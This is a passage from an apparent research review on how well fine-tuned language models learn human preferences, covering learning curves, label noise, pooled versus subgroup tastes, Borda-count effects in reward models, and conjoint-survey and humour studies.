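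A second survey, about sports cars, gave a less favourable result. Using GPT-4o's answers alone increased the error by 202 points after fine-tuning on 50 examples, but by only 153 with ten examples in a few-shot prompt. After correction, the fine-tuned version was again the best of the four when starting from 50 human answers. These results concern a population's average weights, and a model could estimate those weights well while predicting individual choices badly.

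### Where do the gains flatten?

A learning curve plots a judge's accuracy against the amount of training data. No one seems to have published one for a commercial model trained on people's taste. Zhou and colleagues report results only for the full set of 5,580 pairs, so it's unclear whether 1,000 pairs would have done nearly as well or 50,000 much better. Estimates of how much data is needed therefore have to come from open-weight models.

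The clearest figures on how much data is needed come from the model that Spangher and colleagues trained on short stories from Reddit. Its AUC rose by 0.037 per doubling of the data between about 6,000 and 24,000 stories, but by only 0.009 per doubling from there to 77,000. For that model and forum, 6,000 stories were too few, but 24,000 were enough for most of the gain.

Results on the *LitBench* data fit this pattern. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of the pairs and reached 79% accuracy on 1,000 others. Fein and colleagues reached 78% with twice as many training pairs. The comparison is loose because the larger model may have needed less data. It may also have seen some of the test stories during training, because its training and test pairs came from the same file and many stories in that file appear in more than one pair.

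A curve can also flatten because the labels are unreliable, even if there is more to learn about readers' taste. *LitBench* can pair a story that has 14 upvotes with one that has 10. If votes arrive independently, the standard error of that difference is about √24, or 4.9 votes, which is larger than the difference of 4. In many such pairs, the story with more upvotes would not be the one readers really prefer, so a score of 78% or 79% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

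Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, found that the error of a model fine-tuned on wine ratings follows a power law, the usual pattern for language models. A simple version is

error = c + a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and c is the error that no amount of data removes. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If b were 0.3, that fraction would be 19%, whether the researchers went from 500 labels to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000, although the second step costs ten times as much. Ye and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a statistical correction and needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a simple average to estimate the mean rating equally well. When they had very few labels, however, prompting with the same kind of correction worked better.

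A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better writer. Raychev and colleagues used their small judges to train story-writing models and had the 32-billion-parameter judge rate the results. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons their writers reached a higher peak rating than those trained by judges that reasoned first. Some judges saved partway through training also produced better writers than the finished, more accurate ones. These ratings come from a model, so human readers might rank the writers differently.

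### More pairs, more votes or more variety?

Someone who can afford a fixed number of human votes has to decide how to spread them. Suppose that 65% of readers prefer the better item in each pair. A single reader's vote then gives the majority's answer 65% of the time, and the majority of five readers gives it 76.5% of the time. As a rough rule, a label that is right with probability q carries (2q − 1)² as much information as a perfect one:

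- one vote: (1.30 − 1)² = 0.09
- majority of five votes: (1.53 − 1)² = 0.28

Five pairs with one vote each are worth 0.45 of a perfect label, while one pair with five votes is worth 0.28. For training, collecting one vote on each of many pairs is usually better, unless new items are expensive. A test set needs several votes per pair, because single votes would lower the ceiling to 65%. Several votes per pair are also the only way to see which pairs people disagree on.

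Extra pairs help less when they reuse the same material. The caption study's 5,580 training pairs came from 279 cartoons, 20 pairs each. The correction for test pairs that share a cartoon gives a rough idea of the cost. If the correlation between pairs from one cartoon is 0.1, the training set is worth about 1,900 unrelated pairs:

5,580 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1,924

Drawing 40 pairs from each cartoon instead of 20 would raise this to about 2,280, while doubling the number of cartoons would raise it to about 3,850. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula is meant for averages, not training. Still, new cartoons should teach a model more than new pairs of captions for old ones.

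Adding more data, or more varied data, doesn't correct a consistent bias in the labels. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on two larger, less filtered versions of their data. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to which story was posted first, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs chosen with regard to posting time but not length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story. Both results were worse than when the same model was trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grows, but if longer stories get more votes for reasons other than quality, the model will learn to prefer longer stories even with a million pairs.

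## Whose taste does a crowd ranking record?

In the caption study, Zhou and colleagues took every training and test label for GPT-4o from the same pooled ranking, so they didn't train or test it on the choices of any one person, or of any group within the crowd. Yet they conclude in the abstract that developers can fix language models' weak creative judgment by aligning them to "specific subgroups and individuals".

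### Two readings of the result

GPT-4o may have learned a subgroup's taste. People who vote in the New Yorker's caption contest are a small and unusual part of the public, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflect a specific audience. They suggest that this audience may react differently to some cultural references or miss certain kinds of joke. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned to recognise captions that almost everyone finds funnier, in which case it would now agree more often with any group of English speakers. Either explanation would account for the rise in accuracy that the study found. To distinguish between them, researchers would need a second audience's preferences among the same captions.

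The closest thing to a second audience is the group of paid workers in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, who agreed with the crowd's ranking on only about 61% of the easier pairs. That could mean the workers had a different taste, but a single New Yorker voter might not do much better. On the contest's three-point scale,

average rating = 2 + (share of "funny" votes) − (share of "unfunny" votes)

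The top ten captions average 1.824, so even for these, "unfunny" votes outnumber "funny" votes by 17.6 percentage points. Comparing the workers with individual voters would be fairer than comparing them with the finished ranking, but the paper doesn't do this.

Some evidence suggests that editors and voters like different captions. Hessel and colleagues found that prompted GPT-4 beat fine-tuned GPT-3 on the crowd's favourites but not on the editors' finalists, and that the three human judges did much better on the crowd's favourites. The expert in the later replication did much worse when the labels came from the crowd. This evidence is not conclusive, because the editors' and the crowd's choices came from different pairs of captions.

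The ranking covers only captions that passed the staff's filter. Its averages weight every rating equally, so someone who rates 200 captions has 40 times the influence of someone who rates five.

### How a high score can hide a minority

Suppose 70% of judges share one taste and 30% share another, and the two groups prefer different captions on 30% of pairs. If everyone votes with their group, the pooled label on each of these contested pairs is the larger group's choice. A model that always follows the majority then scores 100% against the pooled labels but only 70% against the minority's preferences, because it picks the caption the minority rejects on every contested pair.

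Lower scores can be just as misleading. The table also includes two less accurate models. One is right on pairs where the groups agree but chooses at random on contested pairs. The other always chooses the majority's preference on contested pairs but is right on only 79% of the rest.

| Model | Pooled labels and majority (%) | Minority, all pairs (%) | Minority, contested pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
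| Always follows the majority | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Guesses on contested pairs | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| Follows the majority on contested pairs, makes mistakes on the rest | 85 | 55 | 0 |

Both of the less accurate models score 85% against the pooled labels, about the same as the tuned GPT-4o's 84.7%. One matches the minority's preferences on 85% of pairs and the other on 55%, barely better than guessing. A model that imitated the minority perfectly would score only 70% against the pooled labels, so a developer choosing between models by that score would reject it.

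Contested pairs may make up less than 30% of the caption study's easier test, because its captions are far apart in the ranking. A caption that 30% of voters find funny and 70% find unfunny averages 1.60. That is well above the average caption's 1.21 but below a typical top-ten caption's 1.82, so few such captions would reach the top ten. The harder test uses captions from the middle ranks and probably includes more captions that divide voters this way.

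Votes on captions are often split. Shahaf and colleagues had crowd workers rank the funniness of captions that made the same joke. Of the pairs ranked by at least five people, only 35% reached 80% agreement. With roughly seven or eight rankings per pair, random ordering would have brought about 13% of pairs to that level. But a split vote doesn't prove that there are two groups. A 60–40 split could come from two groups that always disagree, or from a single group whose members each pick the first caption 60% of the time.

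### What a group label is worth

A model trained on individual votes can at least learn how divided people are. Suppose caption A gets 70% of the votes on a contested pair, and the model doesn't know which group each voter belongs to. If it gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 log₂ p − 0.3 log₂(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when p is 0.7, the share of the vote. A 50–50 guess gives a loss of one bit, or 0.69 using natural logarithms. If the training data also included each voter's group, the model could predict every vote with certainty, and the loss on a contested pair would fall from 0.88 bits to zero. Since 30% of pairs are contested, the average reduction over all pairs would be 0.26 bits.

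The one-letter labels in the caption study carry less information than individual votes. Training on them pushes the model towards certainty that the higher-ranked caption is better, even where many voters would disagree.

Real groups rarely differ as sharply as in this example. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size prefer caption A. Without group labels, the best prediction is 0.5 and the loss is one bit. With labels, the loss is 0.993 bits, a saving of 0.007. On a test set of 1,000 votes, the standard error of that saving would be nearly 0.005 bits, so researchers could easily miss it.

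The model would also struggle to learn such a small difference. Even researchers who knew what to look for would need about 400 votes, 200 from each group, for a ten-point difference to equal two standard errors. Groups may differ in dozens of ways, such as how much they like puns or jokes about lawyers. The caption study's 5,580 examples would be enough to detect about 14 differences of this size if each example were relevant to only one.

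Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information about a rater helps a model predict that person's ratings. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to predict individual ratings with and without this information, then compared the losses on raters who weren't in the training data. The tasks included political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot responses and moral judgments.

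Examples of a person's earlier ratings helped most. A short description of the person's values, written by another model from those ratings, helped second most and kept over 70% of the ratings' useful information. Demographic details generally added little, except on the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

They also sorted raters into groups using the value descriptions. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information on toxic responses and 51% on political opinions. Raters fell into recognisable groups on these tasks, but age, sex and similar traits often predicted poorly which group a person belonged to. None of the datasets involved jokes, but if humour works the same way, comparing lawyers with students might reveal little difference even if caption voters fell into two clear groups.

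### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as a voter's group or mood. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method on pooled comparisons ranks items by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

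The result can differ from what the majority wants. Suppose 60% of readers rank three captions in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The Borda counts are:

- X: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- Y: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- Z: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The reward model will score caption Y highest, even though 60% of readers prefer X to Y. Without caption Z, X would score highest. An A/B judge could still learn the majority preference for X over Y, because it doesn't score captions separately.

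Neither kind of model can learn from comparisons how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to poorer users. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten, users gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

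The New Yorker's system avoids part of this problem because voters rate captions instead of comparing them. The average rating partly reflects how strongly voters feel, though a voter who loves a caption can give it at most three points. GPT-4o learned to predict which caption had the higher average, so the Borda result doesn't apply directly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful chatbot response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both together, without information about which instruction each rater had followed. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness gave the harmful response the higher score in 52.4%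 of pairs, and the model trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The pooled model did so in 25.1%, a compromise that matched neither group of raters.

They could detect the mixture without knowing which instruction each rater had followed. They trained more models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, differences between the responses explained 77% to 89% of the variation in predicted scores when all raters had followed the same instruction, but only 53% when the labels were mixed. Researchers could use this method to look for hidden groups among caption voters, but it wouldn't identify who was in them.

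### Do pooled models serve minorities worse?

Pooled rankings can only represent the people who take part. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowd workers who label data. It is hard to show that a trained model serves such a group worse than others.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) studied a dataset in which five people rated how offensive each text was, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model that saw only the text missed the average rating by 0.49 points. Its error was 0.76 points when the average included only raters from the group that the text targeted. Giving the model the raters' demographics and their answers to a survey about online content reduced this second error to 0.59.

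This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model had learned the majority's view at the minority's expense, because the targeted group's average often comes from only one or two people, which makes it harder to predict than an average of five. When the model predicted individual ratings, its error was 0.89 for members of the targeted group and 0.88 for everyone. Adding information about the raters cut these errors by similar amounts, to 0.73 and 0.69. The results show that raters' backgrounds and opinions help predict their ratings, but not that the text-only model served the targeted groups worse.

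Later work has a similar difficulty. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with DPO on two datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses. They measured the margin by which the model gave each person's preferred response a higher probability than the other response. In both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller than the overall average for education levels with few raters. Those groups counted for little in the average, so it hid their smaller margins.

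But each test used only 425 examples, so the smallest groups' results are based on very few choices. People in different groups may also have judged different responses. Sorensen and colleagues used a version of PRISM, one of these datasets, with about 8,000 comparisons and 8,000 ratings, or one person per comparison. A group's margin could therefore be low because its members had harder choices.

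### One taste or many?

Cristina Gârbacea argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should largely stop pooling people's preferences. In her view, a model trained on pooled preferences is fitted to an average user who may not exist, and the result is "preference mediocrity". The problem grows with the number of qualities on which people differ. If 60% of readers agree with the majority on each of three unrelated qualities, only 22% (0.6³) agree with it on all three. Gârbacea expects personalisation to help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark for personalised models.

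One argument for pooling is that much disagreement may be noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank items in the same order as average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every item and independently between items. Disagreement caused by random moods and lapses of attention could meet these conditions. They fail when some people love a caption and others hate it, because opinions about that caption vary more than opinions about a bland one.

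Pooling also makes better use of scarce data. If 30% of 5,580 votes come from the minority, a separate model for that group would have only 1,674 to learn from. From those votes it would have to relearn everything the two groups agree on, which covers 70% of pairs in the earlier example. Personalisation might then make both groups worse off, unless the models share what they learn about those pairs. Crowds have a similar advantage over small panels. Hessel and colleagues point out that voters greatly outnumber the New Yorker's editors, so the crowd's ranking may be a more dependable target.

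Another objection to personal models is that society needs shared standards. Auditors can examine one model more easily than millions, and people who only receive what they already like may never discover anything else. Gârbacea proposes personalising style and tone but keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. This is hard to apply to humour, because the tone that makes a joke funny to one reader may make it insulting to another.

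Pooling suits a magazine that prints the same captions for everyone, but knowing about subgroups could help even there. The three captions with the highest averages might all appeal to the same 70% of readers, and the editors could then please more people by choosing two for the majority and one for the minority. A service that can show each reader different jokes has a much stronger reason to learn separate tastes, if it has enough data.

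### A test on contested pairs

Pairs on which two audiences prefer different captions can separate the two readings of the caption study. If fine-tuning taught GPT-4o the taste of New Yorker voters, the tuned model should choose the caption those voters prefer on these pairs clearly more often than the original model does. If fine-tuning taught only general joke quality, the model's choices should change little on these pairs, but should match both audiences more often on pairs where the audiences agree.

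Zhou and colleagues already have the data for a small version of this test. The majority of their five experts disagreed with the crowd on 8 of the 50 easier pairs and 17 of the 50 harder ones. The paper doesn't report which captions the tuned model chose on those 25 pairs. If it chose the crowd's caption on 20 of them, guessing would be an unlikely explanation, because a random guesser would do that well only about once in 500 tries. But five people are a small sample, and most experts in general might agree with the crowd on some of those pairs. On those, choosing the crowd's caption would match both groups' taste.

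The contest's raw votes would allow a larger but still incomplete test. NEXT, the system that runs the voting, has a public archive of over 89 million ratings from 155 contests. The archive records which ratings came from the same visit and includes some captions that the system chose at random. Researchers could look for groups of visitors with similar ratings, then find the captions the groups disagree on. But visitors get a new ID each time they open the page, so researchers can't follow one person's taste from week to week. The archive's description also doesn't mention any demographic information, so they couldn't say who the groups are.

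A better test would have two audiences, such as regular New Yorker readers and people who never read the magazine, judge the same pairs from cartoons the model hasn't seen. Each pair would need several votes from each audience, half to identify contested pairs and half to score the model, because otherwise some chance splits would count as real differences in taste. If the two audiences disagreed as often as the crowd workers and experts in Jha's study, 1,000 pairs would include about 92 contested ones. The model's score on those would have a standard error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that sided with New Yorker readers 65% of the time from one that favoured neither audience.

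## Does a commercial model fine-tuned with group labels reproduce differences between groups?

Zhou and colleagues wrote that aligning a model with one particular audience "should not be a hard task" if the model has good explanations of the captions, but they didn't try it. A direct test would train a model on judgments labelled with each judge's group, then check whether its answers for two groups differ as the groups' own judgments do. In the clearest test of this kind, *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Americans' choices between laptops and between toothpastes.

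### Putting a price on a feature

People find it hard to say how much they would pay for fluoride in their toothpaste. Conjoint analysis, the method used in the vaccine survey, estimates the amount from their choices between products. Brand and colleagues ran five conjoint surveys in April 2024, each with about 300 people. Each person saw 12 pairs of products, picked one product from each pair, and said whether they would really buy it. One pair might offer a Microsoft Surface for $1,400 with a 13-inch screen and a MacBook Air for $1,000 with a 15-inch screen and more storage.

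A product's score is the sum of its features' weights, and as in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the chance of choosing one product over the other. In a pilot study, Brand and colleagues had an older OpenAI model answer the toothpaste questions. Fluoride added 1.647 to a toothpaste's score, and each extra dollar of price took away 0.484:

willingness to pay for fluoride = 1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40

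Adding fluoride to a tube was therefore worth $3.40, compared with $3.27 in an earlier survey of real shoppers.

### Better averages, within one kind of product

One survey of 300 people, each making 12 choices, supplies about 3,600 training examples. Brand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one survey, then tested it against a second survey with different respondents and some new features.

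Fine-tuning brought the toothpaste results much closer to people's. The untuned model's answers implied that fluoride was worth $9.30, against $2.90 for people, and that cucumber and pancake flavours would make toothpaste more valuable. The training survey included only mint, cinnamon and strawberry flavours. After fine-tuning, the implied value of fluoride fell to about the human level, and cucumber and pancake both made toothpaste less valuable, as they did for people. The model still underestimated people's dislike of pancake toothpaste, at −$2.40 against about −$7.00.

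Fine-tuning on laptop choices also brought the model's value for a built-in projector close to the human figure, even though the training survey didn't include that feature. The untuned model's value was $1,074, more than three times the human figure. But GPT-4o came close without fine-tuning, at $333, so a newer model might not have needed the training for this feature.

The gains didn't carry over to tablets. When Brand and colleagues asked the laptop-trained model about them, its values for brand, storage and memory were further from people's than the untuned model's were. Its value for screen size was closer in dollars but had the wrong sign. One reason may be that the two products barely overlap. In the surveys, the smallest memory for laptops, 8 GB, was the largest for tablets.

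### Group labels in the prompt alone

Brand and colleagues first tested for group differences without fine-tuning, by adding a label such as "female" or an income bracket to the instruction. The table shows the difference between groups in the extra amount they would pay for a MacBook over a Surface, calculated from the paper's estimates for each group.

| Gap in the value of a MacBook | People ($) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted ($) |
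|---|---|---|
| Income over $150,000 minus under $50,000 | 213 | 725 |
| Women minus men | 212 | 97 |
| Democrats minus Republicans | 72 | 625 |
| White minus Black | 112 | 451 |
| College minus no college | 190 | −44 |
| Over 42 minus under 28 | −118 | 53 |

The model got the direction right in four of the six comparisons but greatly exaggerated three of those four differences. Its party gap was almost nine times too large. Brand and colleagues note that the model extended the income pattern to features on which people of different incomes hardly differed. For example, people earning under $50,000 valued a gigabyte of memory at $17.80 and those earning over $150,000 valued it at $19.40, while the model's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60.

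Willingness to pay is a feature's weight divided by the weight of price, which may explain part of the exaggeration. If the label "over $150,000" mainly makes price matter less in the model's answers, every feature will seem worth more. For this group, the model favoured higher prices when everything else was equal, which makes willingness to pay meaningless, so the $99.60 shouldn't be read as a real dollar value. The model still exaggerates the difference between income groups when this bracket is left out. Between the lowest bracket and the $75,000–150,000 bracket, its value for a gigabyte rose from −$4.40 to $22.90, while people's rose only from $17.80 to $22.10.

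The labels also affected whether simulated customers bought either laptop. Those earning under $50,000 turned down both 95% of the time, compared with 49% for real people in that bracket. The model seems to have linked a modest income with not buying a laptop at all.

Labels had large effects here, whereas persona prompts barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on captions. This is probably because income has an obvious connection with laptop prices and there are plenty of stereotypes about who buys Apple products, while being a lawyer suggests much less about which caption someone will find funny.

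Newer models still have difficulty reproducing group differences when researchers only prompt them. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies from political science with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real one. The models often got the direction of an average effect right but its size wrong, and their estimates of how effects varied between subgroups were even less reliable. Switching models often changed an estimate by more than its sampling error. Hung and colleagues regard their results for average effects as an upper bound on accuracy, because the models' training data may include the published studies.

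### Group labels in the training data

Brand and colleagues then added income and gender labels to the training examples. The examples came from about 3,550 choices by the 296 people in the first laptop survey who had given both their income and their gender. Each example began with a description such as a female customer earning between $75,000 and $150,000. The researchers asked the tuned model about customers of different incomes, genders and political parties, one label at a time, and compared its answers with those of the people in the second laptop survey.

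| Gap between groups | People ($) | Prompted ($) | Fine-tuned ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook, women minus men | 299 | 1 | 12 |
| MacBook, highest minus lowest income | 256 | −155 | 14 |
| MacBook, Democrats minus Republicans | 410 | 104 | −16 |
| Projector, women minus men | 63 | 220 | −6 |
| Projector, highest minus lowest income | −77 | 2,905 | 22 |
| Projector, Democrats minus Republicans | 53 | 875 | −19 |
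| Memory per GB, highest minus lowest income | −1 | 106 | 5 |

The fine-tuned model gave nearly the same values regardless of the group label. Men valued a MacBook at −$50 and women valued it at $249, but the model gave $45 for men and $57 for women. The result for political party is weaker evidence than the others because the training examples didn't mention politics.

The prompted model exaggerated the gaps on projectors and memory, but on MacBooks it produced almost no difference between men and women and reversed the income gap. In the first survey, it had produced a gender gap of $97 for the same brand. The main change was that the second set of questions also mentioned projectors, so a prompted model's group differences can depend heavily on what else is in the question.

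Some of the flattening was an improvement. Rich and poor people valued memory almost equally, and after fine-tuning the model's values for the two groups were nearly equal too. But men and women clearly differed on MacBooks, and fine-tuning pulled the model's estimates for both towards a common value. Before fine-tuning, the model's estimate was $323 too low for women and $24 too low for men. Afterwards it was $193 too low for women and $95 too high for men. The estimate therefore became more accurate for women and less accurate for men, although men made up over 40% of the people in the training data.

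### Were the human differences real?

The human figures are estimates too, and some come from small groups. Only about 39 people in the first survey and 33 in the second earned over $150,000. The estimates also exclude the roughly half of choices after which the person said they wouldn't buy. That leaves about 250 choices for the top bracket in the first survey.

The two surveys had different respondents, so comparing them helps show which differences are reliable. The gender gap on MacBooks was $212 in the first and $299 in the second. The party gap was $72 in one and $410 in the other, so its size is very uncertain. The income gap between the top and bottom brackets was similar in both surveys, at $213 and $256, but people earning $75,000–150,000 valued a MacBook at $51 in the first and $212 in the second.

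The gender gap is therefore the best test, and the model failed it. The choices it was trained on contained a gap of $212, but the model produced a gap of $12, about a twentieth as large. Sampling error in the second survey can't explain the difference, because the $212 gap was in the training data.

### Why didn't the labels help?

Using the group label may have reduced the training loss very little. The reduction is small when groups differ only slightly, and gender matters to the MacBook comparison only when the two laptops are of different brands. But a $212 gender gap affects a choice about as much as a $200 difference in price, which is a full step on the survey's price scale. If price clearly affected people's choices, the effect of gender should have been visible too.

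The test prompts may also have weakened the labels' effect. Every training example gave both gender and income, but the test prompts gave only one. Microsoft advises keeping the same instruction after training, which suggests that this mismatch could matter. Brand and colleagues don't report testing the model with both labels, for example on women in a particular income bracket, as the training format did.

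GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have been too weak. Brand and colleagues attribute the lack of group differences to "the current state-of-the-art models of GPT", but they tested segments only on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024. They tried GPT-4o, two Claude models and two Llama models on the first laptop survey, without fine-tuning or group labels. In the abstract of their April 2026 revision, they are more cautious about untuned models, calling the models' estimates "often inaccurate", and again report no similar improvement for differences between customer segments. The abstract doesn't mention a newer fine-tuned model. OpenAI is retiring tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so anyone repeating the test would need a different model.

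Brand and colleagues suggest that marketers may have to train a separate model for each segment. *How Well Do LLMs Predict WTP?*, the Marketing Science Institute's summary of the paper, repeats this advice. The idea is reasonable because fine-tuning moved the model's average towards that of the people in the training data. A model trained only on women's choices should move towards women's average without having to use a group label.

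Brand and colleagues didn't test separate models for each group, and the limited data would make this difficult. Splitting the 296 people by gender and four income brackets would leave an average of 37 people and 444 choices for each of eight models. Splitting by gender alone seems much more practical, since it would leave about 130 men and 160 women. Testing separate models would also help explain the failure. If two separate models reproduced the gender gap and one labelled model didn't, the data must have been adequate and the problem must lie in how the labelled model used the label.

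### GPT-4.1 and a treasure robbery

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuning LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on far less data, using parts of an experiment with 929 American adults. The study concerns beliefs and decisions instead of taste, but they examined how well the model's answers fitted different ethnic groups.

The participants played robbers choosing between two beaches with buried treasure. A queen announced, truthfully or not, that she had installed new security. Participants estimated the chance that the security was at the first beach only, the second only, or both. Then they robbed one of the beaches or gave up, with real money at stake. Eight versions of the game varied the announcement and how much the queen valued each treasure.

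Wang, Hunt and colleagues made six fine-tuned models, using a quarter of the responses from one, four or all eight versions. For each amount of data, they trained one model on randomly chosen people and another on numbers from each ethnic group that were as equal as the data allowed. Every model then answered as each of the 929 participants, whose demographic details were in the prompt. A belief pattern in the table is one combination of the three chances. The last column counts the statistically significant effects in the human data that also appeared in the model's data with the same sign.

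| Source of answers | Training responses (approx.) | Distinct belief patterns | Human effects recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 340 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| One version, random | 30 | 374 | 0 |
| One version, equal groups | 30 | 244 | 5 |
| Four versions, random | 115 | 291 | 9 |
| Four versions, equal groups | 115 | 278 | 10 |
| Eight versions, random | 230 | 308 | 7 |
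| Eight versions, equal groups | 230 | 338 | 9 |

The prompted model gave only 19 different patterns of answers for 929 people. Fine-tuning on about 30 human responses raised that to at least 244. Random answers would give even more patterns, so variety alone is not evidence that a model reproduces human differences. The model with the most patterns, 374, varied its answers about as much as people did, but it recovered none of the 13 human effects, so its answers did not vary for the same reasons.

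Other measures show that the training did more than add noise. Wang, Hunt and colleagues compared the distributions of the models' and people's beliefs using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Every tuned model at least halved this distance. The prompted model almost always robbed the beach it had just rated most likely to be guarded. People did this 24.7% of the time, and the two models trained on all eight versions did it 23.8% and 24.4% of the time.

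Even the best tuned model missed three of the 13 effects that were significant in people and produced false positives for a third of those that were not. Wang, Hunt and colleagues recommend using such models to plan a study, for example to decide how many people to recruit, but advise against replacing participants with them.

### Did equal sampling help minorities?

Fine-tuning reduced the distance for every ethnic group, but training on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably help minorities more than random sampling did. The fit was always closest for White participants. Wang, Hunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's demographic bias remained after fine-tuning.

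That may be right, but the distance measure tends to be smaller for larger groups. Even if a model reproduced every group's beliefs perfectly, and the answers fell evenly into ten ranges, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.07 between 600 people and their simulated counterparts, and about 0.25 for a group of 50. White people were probably by far the largest group, since the participants came from Prolific, where 69% of Brand and colleagues' respondents were White. The paper doesn't describe a correction for group size. Comparing each minority group with an equally large random sample of White participants would remove this problem.

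Another result suggests that the model hardly used the labels. When Wang, Hunt and colleagues retrained one of their models without any demographic information, its distance from each ethnic group stayed about the same. The model had apparently learned how people in general answer, which brought it closer to every group. The ethnic groups may also have held much the same beliefs about the queen's announcement, leaving little for the labels to add. The study measured how close the model came to each group, but not whether the differences between groups in the model's answers matched those in people's answers.

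### Policy choices in Brazil

Of these studies, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is the closest in form to the caption study. It used 8,719 pairwise choices between government policies, made by 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. One choice was between more privatisation and action against tax evasion. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open-weight models on the choices of half the volunteers, with each person's age, sex, education, politics and location in the prompt, and tested them on the other half.

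Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted 70.4% of the choices made by people who weren't in its training data, and the best open-weight model, Llama 2 7B, predicted 76.7%. The untuned models always picked the first option, so fine-tuning can't be usefully compared with prompting.

All four models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. These gaps remained after Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Equal representation in the training data didn't produce equal accuracy for GPT-4.1 either. The original models may have encoded more information about liberal views, or liberals may have made more predictable choices.

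These group differences are less certain than the paper implies. The paper reports a margin of about 0.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy. Half of the choices is about 4,360 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 0.7 points even if every choice were independent. They may not be, since each person made about 33 of them.

Accuracy by group also doesn't show whether the model learned what separates the groups. A model that ignored the labels and always picked the more popular policy would also be more accurate for whichever group was closer to the overall ranking. Gudiño and colleagues found that changing which demographic details they included made little difference when they used the models to estimate that overall ranking. They don't report how well a model without any labels predicted individual choices, which would show how much the labels helped.

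*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved predictions of how much money people would want in return for giving up digital and traditional goods, but that accuracy varied between demographic groups.

### Nothing similar for humour, fiction or art

No one seems to have published a test of whether a commercial model fine-tuned on group-labelled judgments of jokes, stories or pictures reproduces the differences between the groups. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computers and humour, lists humour suited to particular audiences and demographic groups as a direction for future work.

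The existing humour studies only prompt the models. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025) had Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, identify the funny parts of stand-up routines while posing as someone of a particular race, age or gender. None of the personas improved its score. As with the caption personas, the researchers didn't compare the model's answers with those of people in each group.

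*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) has information about the people judging. It uses records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 rounds that people had already played. The models chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Always choosing the card that was most popular overall would have matched the player 19.1% of the time.

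Fettach and colleagues found no clear sign that the models matched some demographic groups better than others, but with 824 identifiable players they couldn't have detected small differences. Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that the groups shared a sense of humour, because a model could match both men's and women's choices on 15% of rounds even if men and women preferred quite different cards.

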